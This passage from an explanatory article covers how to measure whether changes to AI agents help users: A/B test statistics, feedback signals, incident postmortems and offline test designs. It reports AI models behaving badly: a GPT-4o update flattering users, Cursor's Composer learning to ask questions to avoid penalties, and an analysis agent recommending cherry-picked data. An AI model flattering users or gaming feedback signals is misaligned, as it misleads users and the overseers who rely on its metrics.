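sessions. For a rise from 60% to 62%, this gives 16 × 0.24 / 0.02² = 9,600 sessions per version. (The 16 is rounded up from 15.7, and a more exact calculation gives about 9,300.) A shop with 2,000 sessions a week would have to wait nearly ten weeks. Detecting a rise of 1 point would take four times as long. In the shop's paired comparison, where 16% of tasks changed result, about 3,100 tasks would be enough to detect a 2-point gain.

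The formula assumes that the team knows whether each session succeeded. If the team relies on ratings and only 5% of sessions get one, as in the OpenHands study, it needs 192,000 sessions per version.

The formula also assumes that the team tests for significance only once, at the planned end. If the team checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant difference, a fix with no effect has about a 19% chance of producing one, instead of 5%. The chance approaches 100% if the team can keep checking forever, as *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) points out.

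Some statistical methods let a team check results constantly. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) defines p-values that remain valid whenever the team decides to stop. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method for confidence intervals, which Adobe built into its testing service. Adobe's 95% intervals have a 95% chance of containing the true difference throughout the test, so they have to be wider than ordinary intervals, which have that chance only at one planned moment.

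Changing the analysis after seeing the data also produces false positives, and AI assistants make this easier. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse A/B tests. In several sessions, the agent recommended questionable techniques such as removing days with unfavourable results. One person asked it, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Such a search used to take an analyst hours and now takes seconds. Meta has started auditing completed sessions for requests like this. Daley and colleagues advise basing launch decisions on metrics, success criteria and a duration chosen before the test begins.

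### Signals without an answer key

The shop can check its database to see whether a refund arrived. For most other requests it has to rely on indirect signals, and each of them can mean opposite things:

| Change after the fix | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ratings | The agent solves more problems | It flatters users or grants refunds it should refuse |
| Fewer rollbacks of its work | The work is better | Users have stopped checking it |
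| More return visits | Users find it helpful | The first visit didn't solve the problem |
| Fewer complaints | Users are satisfied | They believe a false promise, or have left |
| Longer, costlier runs | The agent does more work | It is stuck in a loop |
| Higher scores from a grader that reads traces | More sessions succeed | Failures have become more convincing |

Few users give **ratings**, and those who do are unusual. In the OpenHands study, they had sent more messages than other users. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict the missing ratings from features such as the user's tone, and used the real ratings to correct for its errors. They report that this made their confidence intervals about 40% narrower. When they compared two Claude models, for example, the interval shrank from between −4% and 12% to between 2% and 8%. Such a large reduction is surprising, because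 the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, which by the standard formula should narrow an interval by about 4%. Perhaps they trained the program on some of the same ratings that they later used it to analyse, which would make it look too accurate.

**The number of messages** had three different meanings in that study. When GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4, users sent 32% fewer messages, and Chen and colleagues concluded that people were giving up. Ratings were also about 8% lower, which supports this conclusion. But in a sample of low-rated sessions, many messages were a bad sign, because users kept trying to recover from errors. When a new version showed users the agent's plan, the researchers interpreted more messages as better engagement.

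**How much of an agent's work users keep** is harder to fake than a polite reply. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, report that Cursor, which makes programming tools, tracks how much of its agent's code remains in a project after fixed periods. Such ratios can still mislead. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a code-suggestion model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. They probably benefited from fewer interruptions, but the acceptance rate alone would suggest a much larger improvement.

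A model can also learn to exploit these signals. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues trained Cursor's Composer model on users' reactions. At one point the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. A team that uses A/B tests to choose among many harness edits could end up exploiting the signals in the same way, though more slowly.

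**Sentiment** requires interpretation. Cursor has a language model read users' replies. If a user moves on to the next feature, the agent probably succeeded, and if they paste in an error message, it probably didn't. Arena, a company that ranks AI models using sessions on its website, counts explicit praise and complaints and checks whether users accept the agent's response to a correction. But a correction can mean the agent was wrong or the user is mentioning a requirement for the first time.

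**Cost and length** are easy to measure but don't show whether the agent's work was useful. Suppose the shop's agent goes from six tool calls per session to nine. It may be checking the return window and the customer's identity, or it may be repeating a search that keeps failing. The team can find out by counting identical calls and reading some of the longest traces. Arena also measures the cost of sessions, and finds that some models with lower prices cost more to use because they take more steps or need more messages from the user.

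A live test that finds little change in quality can still settle whether a more expensive option is worth paying for. Heule and Katz tried a more expensive model for summarizing conversations, found a negligible difference in quality, and dropped the idea.

**Graders that read traces** can cover every session, but people still need to label a sample from each version. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains that Cursor looks for consistent movement across several signals instead of relying on one. This makes sense because, with 20 independent signals, a useless fix has a 64% chance of showing a statistically significant change in at least one of them.

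### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code noticed faults that Anthropic's tests and staff had missed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | March 4 | April 7 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
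| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 | It was forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices |
| A prompt line limiting the length of its messages | April 16 | April 20 | Its coding was worse |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems.

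The tests of the change in reasoning effort correctly showed that medium effort made the agent slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic wrongly assumed that users would welcome the trade. Most users stayed on medium effort even after the company made the setting more visible, which could easily have looked like approval. Anthropic learned from users' complaints that they would rather have the more capable agent by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

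The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour or more, to make resuming the session cheaper. But the bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had done things.

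The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by staff. A fixed batch in which every task runs without a break would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

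An ordinary A/B test could have missed this bug too. Suppose 5% of sessions are idle for over an hour, and the bug lowers the success rate in those sessions from 60% to 40%. Overall success then falls by only 1 point, which takes 38,400 sessions per version to detect. Comparing only the idle sessions would take about 100 of them per version, which would mean running about 2,000 sessions per version to collect enough. But someone would have to think of separating sessions by idle time.

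The prompt line told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they reversed the change. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the margin of error, and the largest drop among many tests is likely to be partly luck, although seeing the same drop in two models makes it more believable.

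Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback through the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online with making it possible to find and fix the faults. Ratings alone would not have given engineers anything to reproduce. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 session files. She found that the agent had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing straight away. Her analysis compared sessions over time without a control group, but the symptoms match the causes Anthropic later identified.

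OpenAI's investigation of Codex also relied on users' reports, because the main product metrics had not immediately shown a problem. After improving its feedback command, the team sorted through more than 100 reports a day. They traced one complaint, about answers that switched language in mid-sentence, to a bug affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The investigation may still have missed a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch) describes one that shipped on October 1, 2025 and was still there the following January, when a user reported it with a way to reproduce it.

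### The update that users liked in testing

Live users can also approve a change that turns out to be harmful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety checks and a small A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns.

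The offline tests of OpenAI's new model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with people. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, two days later, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

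*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the version was too eager to keep conversations going and validate the user.

An agent exists to serve its users, which is a reason to give live users the final say on whether it has improved. The case partly supports this view, since users complained almost immediately after the full launch about a fault that the tests had missed. But the A/B test had also used live users, and its results favoured the update. In that test OpenAI had recorded users' clicks and visits, whereas the later complaints described what was wrong.

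The clicks were also a poor independent check, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals it trained the model on, and then used the same kind of data to judge the result. The same problem arises whenever one grader both guides a fix and scores it. OpenAI believes the added signal helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

An average can also hide harm in a minority of conversations. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert raises the possibility that the new model was a much better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test may have measured the average correctly, and OpenAI would still have been right to withdraw the update.

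The LessWrong essay argues more generally that companies mostly judge A/B tests by whether users stay, so the tests will favour changes that keep people talking, whether or not the changes help them. It concedes that this effect is weak so far, because each test only decides whether to keep one update. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

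User reactions are therefore essential evidence about a fix, but they shouldn't automatically determine whether the fix is kept. The shop's return-window instruction makes the agent refuse refunds that it used to grant by mistake. Customers who are refused will probably give lower ratings, and a shop that went by ratings alone would remove an instruction that works as intended. OpenAI now commits to blocking launches over qualitative concerns, even when A/B tests look good.

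### What live measurement costs

A live test exposes real users to any faults in the new version. If a change lowers the shop's success rate by 2 points, a test with 9,600 sessions on the new version causes about 190 extra failures. Companies limit the damage by releasing changes to a small "canary" group first, but a small group reveals only large faults. With 500 canary sessions, the shop could reliably detect only drops of about 6 points or more, however large the comparison group.

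Anthropic was using canary releases in August 2025, but three infrastructure bugs still reached users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that one of them at first sent only 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The company's tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

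Those bugs were harder to investigate because Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. The rules protect people who paste confidential work into a chat, but they also kept engineers from seeing many of the examples they needed. A team that wants to read live sessions has to decide whose it may read, what to remove from them and how long to keep them.

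Live tests are weakest at detecting rare harms. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. If an update raised that rate by a tenth, 56,000 more people would show such signs. An A/B test would need about 2.4 million users per version to detect the increase reliably, even if it could identify every case. Some harms also take months to develop, and by then a typical test has long ended.

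The shop has too little traffic for such tests. If its agent sends a refund to the wrong person once in 10,000 sessions, and a fix doubles that rate, detecting the change would take about 235,000 sessions per version. At 2,000 sessions a week, that is four and a half years. The team could look for this fault much sooner by writing test conversations in which someone asks for a refund to another person's account.

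## Combining fixed batches with organic sessions

Live tests are too slow for trying out every idea. *How to test agent experience changes without shipping them* (Microsoft, 2026) reports testing a dozen changes that people thought would improve an agent's work on a software upgrade. Most of them failed. Running twelve fixes through ten-week A/B tests one after another would take the shop more than two years. A fixed batch could rule out most of the bad ones in an afternoon, but some of the fixes that pass might not help customers.

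Several designs are meant to keep the control of a fixed batch while drawing more on real sessions. Each narrows only some of the four gaps (chance, grader, fit and usage).

### Building a batch from sampled sessions

The shop could replace its invented tasks with tasks from its own traffic:

1. Draw 300 sessions at random from a recent month, without looking at how they turned out.
2. Remove names, addresses and other personal details.
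3. Restore the order database to its state at the start of each session.
4. Decide what a correct outcome would be and write a check for it.
5. Record which sessions the team couldn't convert, and why.

The last step matters because the sessions that are easy to convert may not be typical. If the shop converts 200 of the 300, and a fix gains 6 points on those but nothing on the others, the average gain across all 300 is only 4 points. METR (2025) built programming tasks from the same repositories as a randomized trial with developers, but left out issues for which the original developer had written no tests.

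A random sample also gives the confidence interval a clearer meaning, because the interval applies to all of last month's convertible sessions rather than to a hypothetical population, as it would with invented tasks.

This design narrows the usage gap because the requests have the right mix and wording, but it can't show how customers would respond to the new agent. It doesn't change the grader gap. The fit gap returns once the team has read the traces, so each final test needs a new sample.

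Taking tasks from related material is easier than rebuilding sessions, but the results can depend heavily on which tasks are selected. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which the company calls its best attempt yet to evaluate user experience, is a benchmark that draws on software repositories. It has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. SWE-2 was 3.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1 and 18.9 points behind on version 2.0, so a team that switched from SWE-2 to GPT-6 Astra would have measured a much larger gain on the newer version.

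### Running logged sessions again

A team can also replay a recorded session with the new agent. The team picks a point in the conversation, restores the database to its state at that point, gives the agent the messages so far and grades what the agent does next. It should also run the old agent from the same point.

When a recorded session is replayed with a new agent, the customer's next message may not fit the new agent's reply. Suppose a customer wrote "jacket is wrong, please sort", the old agent asked whether the problem was the size or the color, and she replied "color". If the new agent asks for her order number instead, her recorded reply makes no sense. If each new reply has an 80% chance of leaving the next recorded message usable, only 41% of conversations are still usable after four exchanges. Those are mostly conversations in which the new agent acted like the old one, so keeping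 only them removes the sessions where the fix changed something.

Grading a single reply avoids this problem, but the old agent still handled the conversation up to that point. A fix that gets the order number early won't raise the score for the fifth message, because by then the old agent has already obtained the number or annoyed the customer.

Replay is therefore best for testing single decisions, such as whether to grant a refund after the return window has closed. OpenAI's simulated deployment, which continues production conversations with a new model, can likewise detect unsafe replies without knowing what the user would have written next. Replay makes the requests in a test closer to those in real use, but it doesn't show how users would react to the new replies.

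### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the old agent answers the customer while the new agent works on a copy of the same request, and no user sees the new agent's output. The requests arrive after the team has finished the fix, so they can't have shaped it, and the fit gap disappears. The comparison is also paired. If the two agents make different refund decisions in 5% of the shop's 2,000 weekly sessions, an employee can read all 100 of those sessions.

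After the first reply, shadow runs have the same problem as replay, because the customer is responding to the old agent. They also need protection against side effects. Microsoft warns that evaluation runs on real services can each cost money or change production data. If the shadow agent could issue refunds, some customers would get two. The shadow agent needs a temporary copy of the database that records its actions, because if its refunds are only blocked, an agent that checks the database afterwards will find no refund and may try again.

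The grader gap remains, and the shop pays to run two agents on every request. But it can find crashes, slow responses and changed decisions before they affect any customer.

### Simulated users

Simulated customers avoid the problem with recorded replies. *From AI Agent Demo to Production* (Yu, 2026) describes using simulated users with varied personas to catch unusual cases before deployment.

But evidence from 2026 suggests that simulated users may differ from real people. Their requests can be too complete, like the τ-bench training tasks that never omit an order number. In the medical trial that Raman and colleagues analyzed, the largest drop came when real users made their own decisions, so a simulation that ended with the agent's advice would have missed it. Neither finding shows how much simulated users differ from real ones in general, and the difference probably depends on the product.

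The shop can measure how its simulated customers differ from its real ones. It gives the simulated customer the requests from 200 recorded sessions, runs the old agent, and checks whether simulated customers write longer messages, leave out less information or give up less often than the real ones did. If 75% of the simulated customers succeed and only 60% of the real ones did, the simulation is too easy, though it could still measure gains correctly if it helps the old and new agents equally.

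A fix that relies on customers' patience is unlikely to help in real sessions as much as in simulated ones. Suppose a new instruction makes a shop's agent ask three more questions in each conversation, and 5% of real customers leave at each question. The shop loses about 14% of its customers, but a test with simulated customers who always answer would not show that loss.

### Staged release

A staged release gives the new agent to a canary group first, then to more users if nothing goes wrong. If the team assigns users at random, each stage is also an A/B test. Commercial tools now support such tests for agents. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes one that compares agent versions on production traffic.

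The team must compare the two versions within each stage. Suppose a fix has no effect, the new agent gets 10% of sessions in the first week and 50% in the second, and the second week's requests are harder:

| Successful sessions | New agent | Old agent |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 130 of 200 (65%) | 1,170 of 1,800 (65%) |
| Week 2 | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) |
| Both weeks | 680 of 1,200 (57%) | 1,720 of 2,800 (61%) |

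The totals make a harmless fix look almost 5 points worse, because most of the new agent's sessions came from the harder week.

A staged release has no fit or usage gap for the people and period it covers. But the chance gap is large in the early stages, and the team has to judge success from indirect signals.

### Replit's system

Replit, whose agent builds web applications from plain-language descriptions, combines a fixed batch of tasks, live tests and an automatic search for faults. It described the system on its blog in June 2026, and ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarizes the post in detail.

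Replit had already learned that an agent can score well on a benchmark and still give users a poor experience. According to another ZenML case study, Replit optimized an early version of its agent for SWE-bench. That version was too methodical for people starting a project, because it created the first five to ten files in loops that took 20 to 30 seconds each.

The fixed batch is ViBench. Each task has a document listing what an application should do, and the agent chooses how to build it. A second agent then operates the finished application in a browser, following test plans written in plain language. The original tasks came from production traces across 15 applications (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, *ViBench*, 2026). According to Vaezipoor, in *Vibe Check*, the team wrote the documents itself, inspired by anonymized versions of applications that users had built. Replit's users, by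 contrast, typically start with just a basic idea (Plushcap, *June 2026 Summaries*, 2026), so ViBench narrows the usage gap more for what people build than for how they ask.

The browser agent matched human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps. That is high for grading such applications; *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) found that pairs of graders agreed on between 31.8% and 93.6% of steps. Small error rates still add up when an application must pass every step. With independent errors on 1% of steps, an application with 50 steps would have a 39% chance of at least one wrong verdict.

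The grader also builds on a method that Replit developed for its agent to test its own work. *Enabling Agent 3 to Self-Test at Scale with REPL-Based Verification*, by Zhong, Zhao and Carelli, describes this method for catching features that look functional but aren't. If the agent and the grader miss the same kinds of faults, the agent won't repair them and the grader won't report them.

Replit runs live A/B tests on most updates that affect the agent, including changes to prompts, tools and the harness, and new models. It tracks whether users continue, what they spend, how they feel and whether they publish an application. Replit reports that enough updates looked promising in controlled tests but made things worse for users that it became convinced production needs its own measurements.

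**The search for faults** uses a program called Telescope, which reconstructs the session from each trace and summarizes what went wrong. It converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries lie close together, and then groups those that form dense clusters. Engineers can see which groups are growing and open typical sessions. Faults that don't show up in the summaries won't form a cluster, so this method could also miss a convincing false promise.

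Agents read the clusters and logs, suggest a cause, write a fix and submit it with their reasoning. They test it on ViBench, gather other evidence and recommend whether to release it. Engineers choose which problems deserve the effort and decide whether to release each fix. The system records failed attempts so that later runs can avoid repeating them.

In one case, Telescope found a small but growing group of sessions in which environment setup (preparing the software an application needs) was failing silently after a cold start. The problem hadn't been obvious in the overall metrics. The loop read the affected traces, wrote a patch, added a regression test and ran ViBench to check that ordinary builds still worked. Engineers approved the patch and released it the same day. Replit says sentiment then recovered and the affected users could continue.

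The patch probably worked, because it addressed a specific technical fault. But ZenML's summary gives no figures and mentions no control group, and sentiment might have recovered for another reason. A short randomized test could have settled this. If the patch cut setup failures from 20% to 5% of cold starts, about 80 cold starts per version would usually be enough to detect the difference.

Other claims about the system vary just as much in their support:

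| Claim | Evidence given |
|---|---|
| The grader agrees with people | Measured: 99% of 1,082 steps |
| Agents do worse when extending their own code | Measured: seven of nine models on ViBench |
| Some updates pass controlled tests and then fail with users | Replit's experience, without a count |
| ViBench predicts performance in production | Asserted, without figures |
| The loop turns weeks of engineering into overnight gains | Asserted, without figures |

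The last two claims come from the announcement of Anthropic's talk *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026). Georgian, the investment firm that helped create ViBench, also owns a stake in Replit, so independent results would be useful.

Chance and repeated use also limit what ViBench can show. In *Partial Routing*, Arya and Jain (2026) ran each of their main ViBench comparisons three times because both the builds and the grading vary. Vaezipoor writes that Replit runs ViBench about ten times a week to help decide on releases. Because ViBench has so few applications, this repeated use could gradually adapt the agent to them, even if nobody intends it.

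*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), a newer version, addresses some of these limits. It has 17 products that grow through 241 feature requests, and nine of the products are withheld from the public. Replit uses it to choose models. The three strongest models pass up to 98% of the test plans but deliver a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. The long series of requests is closer to how people use Replit, although the products imitate widely used software instead of coming from sampled sessions. Withholding nine products stops other developers from tuning to them, but their scores will still become less informative if Replit keeps using them to choose models.

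### Checking whether the batch predicts live results

A company that has run both kinds of test on past releases can compare the results directly. It plots the reported gain of each release against the gain in its A/B test and fits a straight line. Suppose a company with much more traffic than the shop has eight releases:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
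| Reported gain | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| A/B gain | 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The least-squares line is

$$\hat L = -1 + 0.5\,R$$

The slope means that each extra point gained on the batch goes with an extra half point in live use. The intercept means that a release with no reported gain would be expected to lose a point in live use. A release with a reported gain of 2 points would be expected to show no live gain. The releases typically lie about 1.6 points from the line. Some of that scatter is noise in the A/B tests, and the rest comes from fixes whose effects differ between the batch and real use.

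Eight releases are too few to fit a reliable line. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.06 to 0.94, and without release 8 the slope would be 0.30. For a new fix with a reported gain of 10 points, the line predicts an A/B gain of 4 points, but the 95% prediction interval runs from −0.5 to 8.5.

Noise in the reported gains also flattens the line. If each gain has a standard error of 1.5 points, the slope would be about 0.63 without it. The flatter line is still right for predicting from an equally noisy score, but it makes the tasks look less relevant than they are.

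The choice of releases can distort the line further. If the company runs A/B tests only on fixes that did well on the batch, it has no live results for low-scoring fixes, and the slope becomes less certain. Including only the fixes that succeeded live is worse. Without releases 1 and 2, which had no positive A/B gain, the slope falls to 0.35, and a reported gain of 2 points predicts a live gain of 1 point instead of none. The company should therefore keep the results of abandoned fixes and sometimes run an A/B test on a harmless fix with a mediocre batch score.

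The line applies only to similar changes tested on the same batch, so one based on prompt edits may not hold for a new model. A paper summarized by Daily AI Digest (2026) proposes judging agent leaderboards by predictive validity instead of average scores, but it does not apply its full method to the 6,000 runs collected.

### A protocol for the shop

The shop has too little traffic to fit such a line soon, but it can still combine the two methods for a single fix.

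To find faults, the team reads 300 randomly chosen organic sessions, along with recent complaints. The complaints provide examples to reproduce, and the random sample shows how common each fault is. Suppose the agent wrongly granted a refund after the return window in nine of the 300 sessions, or 3%. Correcting this fault can raise overall success by only about 3 percentage points, or perhaps 5 or 6 if the sample understated how common the fault is. If the fixed batch shows a gain of 10 points, the team should suspect that it contains too many late refund requests or that chance inflated the score.

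**The team develops the fix using one set of tasks.** It builds 60 tasks from the sessions it has read, including some sessions that went well. It runs the old agent several times on each task that shows the fault to confirm that the failure repeats.

**Choose on a second set.** It runs the old agent and four versions of the instruction on 100 other tasks, three times each.

The team confirms the result once on fresh tasks. Someone who hasn't seen the fix builds 200 tasks from a later week's sessions. The team runs both agents on them, and a script that wasn't used in the search compares each refund decision with the shop's policy. A person checks a random sample of the runs without knowing which agent produced each one.

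The team can run an A/B test in less than ten weeks by measuring the gain only among the customers the fix is meant to help. If 20% of customers open by asking for a refund, and an overall gain of 2 points occurs entirely among them, their success rate rises by 10 points. Detecting that takes about 384 refund sessions per version, or roughly two weeks. The team should identify these sessions from the customer's first message, before either agent has replied, so that the fix can't influence which sessions count. It should also watch the other sessions for harm, though in two weeks the test would reliably detect an overall drop only if it were larger than about 4 points.

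If reading a session takes five minutes and building a task takes half an hour, the costs are as follows:

| Step | Cost to the shop | What a small team can drop |
|---|---|---|
| Find | 25 hours of reading | Two thirds of the sample |
| Write | 30 hours | Most tasks without the fault |
| Choose | 50 hours and 1,500 runs | The whole step, if there is only one candidate |
| Confirm | 100 hours, 400 runs and some checking | Most tasks, if an A/B test will follow |
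| A/B test | Two weeks, with some customers exposed to a possibly worse agent | The test, if traffic is too low |

The total is about 205 hours, far too much for one instruction, but the team can spread it over many fixes. The team can use the first two sets of tasks for months, and can add each confirmation set to them after using it once for confirmation.

A single developer can manage a much shorter version. In *Is the cheap model good enough?*, Bennett (2026) built a set of tasks from an agent's traces and used it to compare a cheaper model with Claude Opus 5.5 on pass rate, cost per solved problem and speed. A small team should cut other steps before the random sample of live sessions and the rerun of the old agent, which take little work and prevent some of the largest errors. A team that skips the A/B test should put the fix behind a switch and run the refund script on every live session,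 so it can quickly turn the fix off if the agent starts refusing valid refunds.
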